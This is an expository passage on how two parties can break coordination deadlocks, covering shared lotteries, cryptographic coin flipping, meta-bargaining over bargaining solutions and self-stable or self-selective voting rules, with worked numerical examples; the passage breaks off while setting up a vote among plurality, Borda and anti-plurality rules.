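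Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, now called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explain it with a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following its instruction when the others follow theirs.

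Sometimes the instructions need to be private. In one of Aumann's examples, the mediator picks one of three action pairs with equal probability. Their payoffs are (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7), so each player expects 5, while the best Nash equilibrium gives each about 4.67. If the players knew that the mediator had picked the middle pair, either could switch actions and get 7 instead of 6. The towns don't need private instructions, because a public coin flip already puts them on the Pareto frontier.

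Aumann was also interested in devices whose odds people disagree about, such as horse races. Suppose the towns agree to build at A if a certain horse wins. If agent 1 thinks the horse has a 70% chance and agent 2 thinks it has a 40% chance, agent 1 expects 2.7 and agent 2 expects 2.6, so both prefer the race to a fair coin. If they swapped opinions, both would prefer the coin. Either way, once the race is over they only need to agree on which horse won.

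In the experiments Forges and Ray review, most people follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell why. But it is still an equilibrium for both towns to ignore the coin and build at A, so the coin helps only if each town expects the other to use it.

### Making a coin together

Two towns that trust no outsider to toss a coin can generate a random result themselves. Each sends the other a 0 or a 1 at the same time, and they build at A if the sum is even and at B if it is odd. If either town picks its number at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the other sends, so neither can bias the result alone. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, and Farrell and Rabin's players use one when they say "odd" or "even".

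The method extends to other odds. If each town sends a whole number from 0 to 99, the last two digits of the sum are equally likely to be anything from 00 to 99. The towns could give A a 60% chance by building there whenever those digits are below 60.

Two players who only talk to each other can't reproduce a mediator's private instructions, because both hear every message. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* avoids this problem by using a mediator who receives a private input from each player and makes one public announcement. The inputs select one of several jointly controlled lotteries, and each player uses its own input to decode the announcement.

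A jointly controlled lottery fails if one message arrives first, because whoever sends the second number can choose the result. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solves this problem for Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and need to decide who gets the car. Alice commits to a secret number by sending Bob a scrambled version of it. Bob then guesses whether the number has a certain property. Alice reveals the number, and Bob wins if he guessed right.

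The scrambling relies on large numbers being hard to factor. Bob multiplies two secret primes to get a number n and sends it to Alice. She picks a number, squares it, divides the result by n, and sends Bob the remainder.

With n = 21, which is far too small to be secure, Alice might pick 2 and send its square, 4. The squares of 5, 16 and 19 also leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. The Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute, is −1 for 2 and 19 and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob guesses whether the symbol of Alice's number is −1 or +1, which he can't tell from the 4.

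Alice can't switch from 2 to 5 after hearing the guess unless she can factor n. Anyone who knew both numbers could find a factor from their difference, since 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 divides 21. In Blum's scheme the primes have 80 digits each.

### Quitting before the end

Alice learns who won before Bob does. If she has lost, she can stop replying and say that his guess never came. Blum therefore has both sign their messages, and gives rules by which a judge, who could be a computer, can force them to finish. Both must already accept the judge's authority.

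Without a judge, Bob needs some way to continue if Alice quits. If he then tossed his own coin and both accepted the result, Alice could gain by quitting whenever she was about to lose. She would win half the time outright and half the remaining times on Bob's toss, or 75% in total.

More rounds of messages can reduce this advantage but can't remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considers any two-party protocol with r rounds in which honest parties always end with the same result. One party can then always cheat in a way that shifts the other's odds by at least

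1 / (8r + 2)

With ten rounds, that is about 1.2 percentage points.

The proof is based on the backup result each party would use if the other quit at a given moment. Before any messages, the two backups are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. At the end they always match, so some message must make a match more likely. A cheating sender can check its own backup just before sending that message. If it likes the result, it sends the message and then quits, which makes the other party more likely to get the same result. If it doesn't, it quits without sending the message.

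An early remedy was to toss many coins and use the majority result, so that quitting could spoil only one toss. Over r rounds, that leaves a bias of order 1/√r. According to *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (2021), Moran, Naor and Segev later reduced the bias to order 1/r, the lowest order Cleve's bound allows.

This bound matters little to the towns, since a bias of one percentage point is worth only 0.01 to the town that gains from it. They can also avoid it by making a town that quits lose the toss. *Quantum weak coin flipping with arbitrarily small bias* (2007) points out that if each side wants a known result, an honest player whose opponent stops sending messages can declare victory. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that Blum's original standard let a cheat bias the toss, but only against itself. Two parties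 can meet this weaker standard despite Cleve's theorem.

Forfeiture can fail if messages get lost, as in the two generals problem. Agent 2 may think agent 1 has quit and build at B, while agent 1 thinks its last message arrived and builds at A.

In larger groups, parties can also collude. Chung and colleagues prove that if at least two parties want each result, no protocol can protect a lone honest party against a coalition of all the others. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives protocols under which even some majority coalitions can't gain by cheating. But *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* (Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues, 2026) shows that against cheaters with unlimited computing power, this weaker kind of fairness is almost never possible once at least half the parties are corrupt.

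A public randomness beacon, which publishes random numbers at regular intervals, is a simpler option for parties who trust its operator. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched one in 2013. The towns could agree on Monday to use the first number published after noon on Friday. An operator could still cheat, so some beacons split the work among several organisations, none of which can control the numbers alone.

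### Breaking the tie by playing again

Two towns that expect to build several bridges can use their own random choices in place of a shared coin toss. On the first bridge, each randomises between insisting on its own site and giving way. If one insists and the other gives way, they agree on a site, and they can use the difference between their choices to coordinate on every later bridge. If both insist or both give way, they randomise again.

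Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study this method for players with identical preferences. Once such players have coordinated, they can repeat the same actions forever or alternate between the two ways of coordinating. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, objects that choosing between these two conventions is another coordination problem. With two rounds and a payoff of 1 for each match, players who use the same convention, whichever it is, expect 1.25 in total. If one repeats and the other alternates, they expect 0.75. If each chooses a convention at random, they do no better than players who ignore the first round, so the regress continues with the choice of convention. Bhaskar credits Goyal and Janssen with a similar criticism.

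Lewis might reply that repeating a success is more salient than switching. Bhaskar's solution is more surprising, because it works only if there is some conflict of interest. Suppose the towns will build two bridges and care equally about both.

| Plan if the first bridge succeeds | Chance that the first bridge succeeds | Expected total for each town |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and randomise again | 48% | 2.40 |
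| Use the same site again | 47% | 2.97 |
| Use the other site next | 50% | 3.10 |

If the winner of the first round also gets the second bridge, each town has more reason to insist, and they fail to agree more often. If the sites alternate, both towns get 5 in total whoever wins the first round, so neither has a reason to insist more than half the time. Both towns do better by alternating, so their conflict gives them a reason to choose it.

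The reason weakens over a longer series. With four bridges, a first success at A could be followed by B, A, B, by B, B, A or by A, B, B, and all three orders give each town two bridges at its favourite site. Bhaskar finds that a single best convention usually exists if the series is finite and the players value later rounds less. If the series is endless and the players are patient enough, infinitely many conventions are equally good. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, suggest that players look for strategies that are simple as well as efficient, and report experiments that support much of their theory. Strict alternation would be an obvious candidate for such a strategy. These conventions all need repeated rounds, so they don't help towns with only one bridge to build.

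### Programs that share a random sequence

Programs that can run each other's code can simulate repeated play before acting once. But if two programs each decide what to do by running the other, neither ever finishes. An earlier design by Oesterheld solves this for two players by having each program, with a small probability ε, act without simulating anything.

This fails with three players, because a program then has to simulate two others. If ε is 10%, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the chance that the process ever stops is at most one in nine.

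Cooper and colleagues get around this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. If the count is three, it simulates all the programs with one, two and three numbers removed from the front of the list, so that their counts are two, one and zero. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process ends.

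A program can't distinguish a real run from a simulated one, and the other programs punish any misbehaviour they observe in the simulated rounds. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs, including those achieved by lottery, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to.

Without the shared list, simulation achieves less. In the paper's example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, but if the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Each pirate's program uses its own private random numbers to detect cheating, so often only one of the other two hires a lawyer, which is not enough. A pirate who cheats three quarters of the time can therefore average at least 10.66. Cooper and colleagues show that this problem affects a broad class of simulation-based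 programs, not just their own.

A shared list makes the coin toss possible for the towns. Programs with only private randomness can't reach (2.5, 2.5), because their choices would sometimes clash. But the list works as well for a 90% chance of A as for a 50% chance, so the towns' programmers still have to choose the odds.

### Who sets the odds

If a lottery picks A with probability w, the towns expect

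(2 + w, 3 − w)

so they disagree about w just as they disagreed about the site. Cryptography can't help here. IACR (2024), a news item from the International Association for Cryptologic Research, describes a method for tossing a coin with any odds that the parties choose, but they have to choose them first.

Defenders of lotteries say equal odds are fair. The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something indivisible, only one can have it, but an equal chance gives each a partial substitute. The political theorist Peter Stone instead values lotteries because they choose without using reasons. When good reasons don't settle a choice, a lottery prevents bad ones, such as favouritism, from deciding it.

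Critics of Broome reply that a chance is no substitute for the thing itself, since the loser ends up with nothing. The towns are better off, because the loser of the toss still gets a bridge. A weakness of Stone's argument is that other arbitrary rules, such as alphabetical order, would also exclude favouritism if nobody had picked the rule with its result in mind. A lottery held too early also excludes good reasons. For example, the toss could go against site A even if it were much cheaper to build on.

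Both defences also assume that the claims are equal or that the reasons have run out, and the towns may dispute this. Suppose agent 1 has twice as many residents and asks for w = 2/3. Agent 2 can reply that towns count equally, whatever their size. Philosophers also disagree about unequal claims. Some would weight the lottery, and others would give the good to whoever has the strongest claim.

### What goes on the list

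Equal chances also depend on what the lottery is between. Suppose agent 1's engineers find a second spot a few metres from A that suits both towns just as well as A does. Equal chances for the three spots would put the bridge at or near A two thirds of the time, which pays (2.67, 2.33). Agent 2 can respond by finding more spots near B. With m versions of A and k versions of B, the effective weight is

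w = m / (m + k)

so each town has a reason to keep adding versions of its favourite.

The towns could count near-copies as one option, but then they would have to agree on what counts as a near-copy. A spot one kilometre upstream might be a version of A or a third site. The towns could instead toss a coin to decide which of them chooses. Adding copies would then make no difference, but the odds would depend on the number of parties. If agent 1's town split into two boroughs, each with a ticket in the draw, it would again win two thirds of the time.

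A lottery over too few options can also be a problem. If a site between A and B would give each town a payoff of 2.6, both would prefer it to the toss, but a lottery over only A and B could not select it.

The towns also have to agree on how to read the coin. If one takes heads to mean A and the other takes it to mean B, they never match. If each picks a reading at random, they match half the time and expect 1.25 each, hardly better than the 1.2 they would get with no shared coin. With a fair coin, neither cares which reading they use, so one announcement before the toss is enough. After the toss, the loser would have a reason to claim that heads meant the other site. Programs that bargain by searching for proofs have a similar problem if they consider possible deals in a random order, because both have to generate the order in the same way.

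A lottery can end the regress if both agents prefer either result to the fallback, both see the same result, and neither can gain by quitting early. The agents must agree before the draw on how to read its result, which is a pure coordination problem. The hardest condition to meet is that both agents accept the same list of candidate protocols and the same odds without needing a further procedure to choose them.

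The original bridge game nearly meets this condition. The game is unchanged if the towns swap places and the sites swap names. So agent 2 can turn any argument agent 1 makes for w above one half into an argument for w below one half, and one half is the only weight that both could reach by the same reasoning. Either town could still refuse the toss, since a town that expects the other to give way would rather have 3 than 2.5. But if they do toss a coin, they don't need another procedure to choose its odds.

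The argument fails once agent 1 has its quarry, because swapping the towns then changes the game. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions now give different odds, and a suitably weighted coin can implement either.

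## Bargaining over the bargaining solution

In the quarry case, agent 1 has a reason to back Nash's rule and agent 2 has a reason to back the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and each can cite respectable axioms. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, modeled this kind of dispute as a game in which each agent names a bargaining solution and a fixed procedure determines the payoffs. Economists call the study of such games meta-bargaining.

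### Cutting down the feasible set

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes the procedure, which works like this:

1. The agents name their solutions at the same time, and each demands the payoff that its own solution gives it.
2. If the two solutions pick different deals, the agents rule out every deal that gives either of them more than it demanded.
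3. They apply the same two solutions to the deals that remain, which produces new demands, and repeat the process.
4. They receive the payoffs that their demands approach in the limit.

Any rule the agents name must be efficient, be unaffected by rescaling their utilities, and treat them equally when the problem is symmetric. It must also be risk-sensitive, meaning that an agent is never worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both meet these conditions.

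*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium for every bargaining problem. If both agents name some other admissible solution, one of them would gain by switching in at least one problem.

### A tariff negotiation

Kıbrıs uses the example of a country that wants to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If they fail, the country stays out and both get 0. In one version the Union, agent 1, gets 1 − t and the candidate, agent 2, gets √t. The square root makes the candidate risk-averse, so it would rather have a certain tariff of 50% than an even chance of 0% or 100%. The frontier is

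u₂ = √(1 − u₁)

Nash's rule gives payoffs of (0.667, 0.577) and a tariff of 33%. Each side's maximum payoff is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them equal payoffs of 0.618, with a tariff of 38%. If the candidate were risk-neutral, both rules would set the tariff at 50%. Its risk aversion hurts it under both rules, but more under Nash's.

Suppose the Union names Nash's rule and the candidate names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The Union demands 0.667 and the candidate demands 0.618. These demands are incompatible, because a deal that gives the Union 0.667 leaves only 0.577 for the candidate, so the cutting begins.

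| Round | Union's demand (Nash) | Candidate's demand (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.582 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.577 |

The Union's demand never changes because each cut removes only deals that Nash's rule would not select, and removing those doesn't affect which deal it selects.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on the most each side could get, and the cuts change that. After the first round, the candidate can get at most 0.618, its own earlier demand, while the Union can still get 0.667. The rule now picks the deal that puts both sides the same percentage below those maximums. Near the Nash point, a 1% loss for one side allows roughly a 1% gain for the other, so the rule has each side give up about half the gap between their demands. The candidate gives up its half, but the Union keeps demanding 0.667.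 Each later round roughly halves the remaining gap in the same way, so the candidate's demand goes from 0.041 above its Nash payoff to 0.019 and then 0.010.

The four possible pairings give these payoffs, with the Union's first:

| | Candidate names Nash | Candidate names Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Union names Nash** | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.667, 0.577 |
| **Union names Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 0.618, 0.577 | 0.618, 0.618 |

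If both name Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the Union gains by switching to Nash's. Once the Union names Nash's rule, the candidate gets 0.577 whichever of the two rules it names. Nalebuff observed that negotiators adopt whatever principle favours them, but here the candidate gains nothing by naming the rule it prefers.

The same thing happens with the towns. If agent 1 names Nash's rule and agent 2 names the other rule, agent 2's demand falls from 2.4 to 2.18, then to 2.09, and approaches 2, and the bridge goes to A.

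In the bottom left cell of the table, each side has named the rule that is worse for it, so their demands are compatible and each gets what it asked for. But a deal that gives the Union 0.618 could also give the candidate 0.618, and the procedure wastes the difference. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the mechanism can produce inefficient results and proposes a modified version that reaches the same conclusions with better properties.

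### Agents who ask for everything

Agents need limits on which rules they may name. If the candidate could name the rule "I get everything I can", it would demand 1 in every round, no cut would ever lower that demand, and the two sides would never reach a deal. The symmetry condition excludes this rule. But a party that favours an excluded rule could object, and the two sides would then have to negotiate over which rules to admit.

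Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes this difficulty with a different game. Any number of agents can play, each may name any bargaining solution, and the game still supports the Nash solution. The agents no longer need to agree on a list of acceptable rules, though they must agree to play Trockel's game.

*The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) studies a procedure based on step-by-step bargaining in which agents may name any rule. Each agent does best by naming the rule that gives it everything, whatever the other does. The result is the discrete Raiffa solution, named after the economist Howard Raiffa, rather than Nash's. One finds it by taking the best deal for each agent that leaves the other at its fallback, making the point halfway between these two deals the new fallback, and repeating.

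In the tariff example, the two sides' best deals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the fallback moves to (0.5, 0.5). The next step moves it to (0.625, 0.604), and it settles at about (0.630, 0.608), a tariff of 37%. Although each side asked for its best deal, the result lies between the two solutions they might have argued about.

### Compromise between sincere opinions

In these games the agents choose their principles to get the best payoff. People may instead disagree because they have different ideas of what is fair. Peris, Subiza and Marco (1995), in *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, start from two agents who each have a notion of a just outcome, and look for a procedure that leads to a compromise. (Agents could also keep their differences, as they do under a rule proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.)

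One approach is to build on what the two sides already agree on. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposes the Minimal Agreement Procedure, which improves the fallback step by step until it reaches the frontier. Suppose each step gives each agent the smaller of the payoffs that the two principles propose for it. In the tariff example, both principles give the Union at least 0.618 and the candidate at least 0.577, so (0.618, 0.577) becomes the new fallback. From there, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both recommend a tariff of about 36%, with payoffs of about (0.643, 0.598) that differ between the rules by less than 0.00001.

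This result is attractive if both sides are sincere. If the Union isn't, it can name the rule that gives it everything while the candidate honestly names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The Union's fallback then rises to 0.618, 0.854 and 0.944 in successive steps, while the candidate's stays at 0. The process still ends on the frontier, but at the point where the Union has everything. If both sides name such rules, each side's smaller payoff is always 0 and the fallback never moves.

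In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) instead base their mechanism, Unanimous-Concession, on concessions. They show that it leads to the Nash solution when the agents hold a matched pair of egalitarian criteria. The Nash solution can therefore emerge as a compromise as well as by winning a contest.

They defend the mechanism partly by the axioms it satisfies, as Nash defended his solution. But people who disagree about the right axioms for a division may well disagree about the right ones for a mechanism too.

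### Another mechanism, another winner

Van Damme's theorem appears to support the Nash solution, but the result depends on the bargaining procedure. If agents could name any reasonable principle and only one survived in every problem, a party that opposed it would have few grounds left for objecting. However, a procedure that didn't change each side's maximum payoff wouldn't put the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at the same disadvantage.

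The economist Youngsub Chun modified the mechanism in 1988 so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is an equilibrium in every problem. This version can also be inefficient. Naeve-Steinweg's *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) repairs some of its defects, and the outcome is still the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, had already found another variant of Chun's mechanism under which only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium. The egalitarian solution gives both agents the same gain over the fallback, so, unlike the other two solutions, it depends on the units used to measure each agent's payoffs. Kıbrıs shows that when both sides are risk-neutral, doubling the Union's payoffs raises the egalitarian tariff from 50% to 67%.

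In the original tariff example, the mechanisms lead to these outcomes:

| Mechanism | Solution it supports | Payoffs | Tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's or Trockel's | Nash | 0.667, 0.577 | 33% |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | 0.630, 0.608 | 37% |
| Chun's | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618, 0.618 | 38% |
| Naeve-Steinweg's variant of Chun's | Egalitarian | 0.618, 0.618 | 38% |

A Union that has seen this table will propose van Damme's mechanism, and the candidate will propose Chun's. Each side's proposal is its earlier demand in a less obvious form. The towns would disagree in the same way, since van Damme's mechanism gives them (3, 2) and Chun's gives them (2.6, 2.4).

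Ordinary models of negotiation are just as sensitive to the rules. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) studies a mechanism in which players can revise their claims or insist on them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The mechanism leads to the Nash solution if players can't revise their claims, and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020), a survey of research that links bargaining solutions to negotiating procedures, reports a similar split in a model where players take turns making offers. High costs of disagreement lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and low costs to the Nash solution.

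The number of procedures that support each solution is poor evidence about which procedure two parties ought to accept. Serrano notes that the Nash solution continues to produce most of the new results, but economists choose which procedures to study, and many of them set out to find one that leads to Nash's solution.

### What convergence can settle

Meta-bargaining challenges premise 5 of the regress argument, that nobody can complete an endless chain of earlier agreements. Van Damme's procedure has infinitely many rounds, but the parties don't have to carry them out, because they can calculate the limit and sign it on the first day. However, those rounds all belong to a single procedure, while the regress requires the parties to agree on a procedure, then on how to choose it, and so on. None of these theorems shows that this chain converges.

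The results are more useful if circumstances have already fixed the bargaining procedure. For instance, a tender with sealed, final bids doesn't let the parties revise their claims, while months of open talks do. If the parties can't change the procedure, they can ask which solution fits it and get an answer that neither side chose. Otherwise, each side will press for the rules that suit it.

Uncertainty about roles could also help the two sides agree on a rule. Suppose they expect to face the tariff problem equally often in each role. Each then averages 0.622 under Nash's rule and 0.618 under the other, so both prefer Nash's. But each would average 0.625 under a rule that maximised the sum of their payoffs. Agents this uncertain might therefore agree on a rule, though not necessarily one that either of them started with.

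The dispute also depends on both sides knowing each other's payoffs. If only the candidate knows how risk-averse it is, Kıbrıs shows that it gains under Nash's rule by acting risk-neutral, which raises the tariff from 33% to 50%. It has the same incentive under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When both sides appear risk-neutral, the two rules give the same tariff, so the sides have no reason to argue over which rule to use.

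Even when the rules disagree, the difference may be small. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, sets the axioms aside, measures the distance between solutions, and finds that the Nash, Raiffa and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are close to one another. In the tariff example, the candidate should accept Nash's rule unless it thinks holding out has at least a 93% chance of getting it the other rule, since 0.577 is 93% of 0.618.

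This gives the towns a reason to argue about principles instead of sites, even though the argument has no natural end. Farrell's model of talk can be used to estimate the benefit. If the towns with the quarry talk for a long time about whether to build at A or B, the chance that they end up without a bridge approaches 25%. If they agree to consider only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules and argue about which to use, it approaches 10%, because both rules are already compromises and each town loses less by giving way. Moving up again, to a choice between van Damme's mechanism and Chun's, leaves the chance at 10%, because those mechanisms lead to the same two outcomes.

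## Rules that choose themselves

Moving up a level no longer helped the towns with the quarry, because van Damme's mechanism and Chun's led back to the same two deals. Premise 4 of the regress argument implies there is always a further level, since every earlier agreement needs its own procedure. A procedure that could approve its own adoption would end the chain.

Such a procedure would be a fixed point, an object that some operation maps to itself. Some economists look for a voting rule that would win if a group used it to vote on voting rules. Others try to design a negotiation in which every proposal to change its terms is already a legal move.

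### Thresholds that survive their own vote

Barbera and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2000) studies groups that accept or reject changes by counting votes. Under rule s, a change passes if at least s members vote for it. The group also uses rule s to vote on replacing rule s. Rule s is self-stable if, for every other rule, fewer than s members prefer that rule to s.

Suppose five members have ideal thresholds of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 votes, and each likes a threshold less the further it is from their own ideal.

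| Current rule | Challenger | Votes for the challenger | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Replaced |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Replaced |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Replaced |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 2 | 4 | Survives |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Survives |

A group that starts with simple majority (rule 3) would vote to replace it with rule 4, and would then stay there because rule 4 is self-stable. Unanimity (rule 5) is also self-stable, so a group that starts with it keeps it, even though three of the five members would prefer rule 4. The rule a group ends up with therefore depends on the rule it starts with. Barbera and Jackson call self-stability an equilibrium concept, and they don't model how a group reaches a self-stable rule or which one it reaches if there are several.

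### Where preferences about thresholds come from

In Barbera and Jackson's model, members choose a rule before they know what they will think of future proposals. Each member favours a change with some probability, independently of the others, and cares only about being on the winning side.

If all the members are equally likely to support a change, they all want simple majority, even if each is 99% likely to oppose any given change. However the group splits, a member is more likely to be in the larger camp than the smaller one, so each wants the larger camp to win. With an odd number of members, simple majority is then the only self-stable rule.

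Members who differ in how often they favour change want different thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, 5 of 16 members favour a change only 1% of the time and the other 11 favour it 99% of the time. The first group's ideal threshold is 14 votes and the second group's is 6. The self-stable rules are 6, 12, 13 and 14. At any threshold from 7 to 11, which includes the simple majority of 9, the 11 members who usually favour change have enough votes to lower it, but at 12 they are one vote short. The same 16 members could therefore end up with a very permissive rule or a very strict one.

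This model can't produce the ideals of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 in the first example. In a group of five, a member wants unanimity only if they are more likely than not to be the objector when exactly one person objects, and this can't be true of two members. But the definition of self-stability applies to preferences from any source.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In an example from Barbera and Jackson's model, five members have ideal thresholds of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 votes. When the threshold is two, the two members who want a higher one can raise it to three. When it is three, the three members who want two can lower it again, so the group could go on changing its rule forever.

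A separate rule for amendments solves this problem. Barbera and Jackson prove that a constitution is self-stable for any group if it uses simple majority for ordinary business and unanimity for changing the threshold. At least one member always doesn't want the threshold raised and at least one doesn't want it lowered, so no change gets unanimous support. The opposite arrangement is fragile. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote for school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. That year, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%.

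An amendment rule raises the question of how to amend that rule itself. Barbera and Jackson acknowledge this in a footnote, and say that a constitution with two rules in effect uses the second at all higher levels too. Unanimity is a convenient final rule because one member who is satisfied with it can block any change to it.

These results depend on members not yet knowing what they will want. Suppose everyone already has a view on the next proposal, and the threshold is at least a simple majority. If the supporters have enough votes, they pass the proposal, and their opponents are too few to change the rule. If they don't, they also lack the votes to lower the threshold. The towns are in this position, since both know which site they want. A rule that requires both to agree is self-stable, but under it they might never build a bridge.

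### Why a dictator always passes

The economist Semih Koray set a harder test in 2000. A self-stable rule has the advantage of being the status quo and only has to avoid losing to a rival. Koray's self-selective rule has no such advantage and has to win a vote on a list of rules that includes it. The voters rank the rules by the candidate each would elect.

Plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first places, can easily fail. Suppose nine people rank three candidates as follows:

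- four people rank Ann first, Bob second and Cal third;
- three people rank Bob first, Cal second and Ann third;
- two people rank Cal first, Bob second and Ann third.

In a group of nine, plurality voting elects Ann with four first places, but a run-off between the top two would elect Bob by five votes to four. If the group uses plurality voting to choose between these two rules, Ann's four supporters vote for plurality and the other five vote for the run-off, so plurality voting selects the run-off instead of itself.

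According to Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Koray's theorem concerns rules that meet three conditions:

- **Universal self-selectivity:** the rule chooses itself over any rival whatever the voters' rankings are, if ties can be broken in its favour.
- **Neutrality:** the rule treats the candidates alike, whatever their names.
- **Unanimity:** the rule elects a candidate whom everybody ranks first.

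Koray showed that for neutral and unanimous rules, self-selectivity is equivalent to Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, this condition means that the group's choice between two candidates should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow had proved that with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship can meet requirements of this kind, so only a dictatorship can meet Koray's. A dictatorship is self-selective because it always elects the dictator's favourite, so the dictator never gains by choosing another rule.

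The theorem is less restrictive for a group whose preferences are already known, because it covers only rules that choose themselves in every possible group. If the nine voters used a run-off to decide between the two rules, they would choose the run-off.

The test doesn't help the towns, because it accepts the two rules they were fighting over and rejects an even-handed one. "Agent 1 decides" selects itself, because agent 1 would decide to keep it, and "agent 2 decides" selects itself for the same reason. A fair coin toss between the towns' proposals does not select itself. If the towns used it to choose a rule, each town would propose itself as the decider, and the coin would pick one of those two proposals, not the coin toss.

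### Majorities that shrink the electorate

Barbera and Jackson's result in favour of majority rule compares it only with other rules that give each member one equal vote. Gafni removes this restriction, partly with decentralised autonomous organisations in mind. Their members govern shared software or funds by voting through programs on a blockchain, and can usually vote to change those programs.

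Suppose five people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to support or oppose any future motion. A member gets their way if at least two of the other four agree with them, which happens 69% of the time. If three members made all the decisions by majority among themselves, each would get their way 75% of the time. All three would gain, and their three votes are enough to pass a rule that takes the vote away from the other two. Those two would then get their way only half the time, by chance.

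The remaining three may not be safe from one another. Suppose someone proposes that either of the first two members can pass a motion alone. Each of those two would still get their way 75% of the time, so they are indifferent to the change. If both happen to vote for it, it passes, and either of them can then pass a motion to become dictator.

Gafni proves a general version of this result for rules under which extra support never defeats a motion, a unanimous yes always passes it and a unanimous no always stops it. If members are equally likely to support or oppose each motion, and indifferent members may vote either way, dictatorship is the only rule of this kind that is sure to survive.

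The result is a little better if indifferent members always vote for the status quo. Gafni then asks which rules would survive whatever the members believed about future motions, as long as they all believed the same thing. Three kinds do:

- a dictatorship;
- majority voting among three fixed members;
- a rule under which one member has a veto but needs the support of at least one partner from a fixed list.

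In the last two cases, some pair of members gets its way whenever the two agree. No change can benefit both of them, because a change can help one only when they disagree, and then it hurts the other.

Whether a rule survives depends heavily on what members believe. If it only has to survive under at least one shared belief, every weighted voting rule with a threshold of at least half the total weight passes. For instance, members who expect one decision to matter far more than the rest will judge a rule by that decision alone, and the side that loses under the current rule doesn't have the votes to replace it.

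Foresight can also protect a rule. The three members who exclude the other two might hesitate if they expected one of themselves to be excluded next. In a computer search of weighted voting rules for small groups, Gafni found that foresight stabilises some extra rules when there are four or five members. These rules give a higher product of the members' payoffs than the rules that are stable without foresight.

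Requiring unanimity for amendments would protect majority voting in any group with an odd number of members. Gafni is wary of relying on this because whoever controls ordinary votes controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule ineffective in practice.

### Climbing until the levels agree

Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita take the regress more literally. They let a group vote on candidates, then on rules for choosing a candidate, then on rules for choosing a rule, and ask whether the level at which it stops eventually ceases to matter. The group has to agree beforehand on a short list of rules, such as these three:

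- **Plurality** elects the candidate with the most first places.
- **The Borda count** gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second place.
- **Anti-plurality** elects the candidate with the fewest last places.

Suppose seven people rank Ann first, Bob second and Cal third, and three people rank Bob first, Cal second and Ann third. Ann wins under plurality and under the Borda count, where she gets 14 points to Bob's 13. But Bob wins under anti-plurality, because nobody ranks him last.

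The group now votes on the rules. Ann's seven supporters put anti-plurality last and don't care about the order of the other two. Say that four of them put plurality first and three put the Borda count first. Bob's three supporters put anti-plurality first, and say that they put plurality second. The three rules then give these results:

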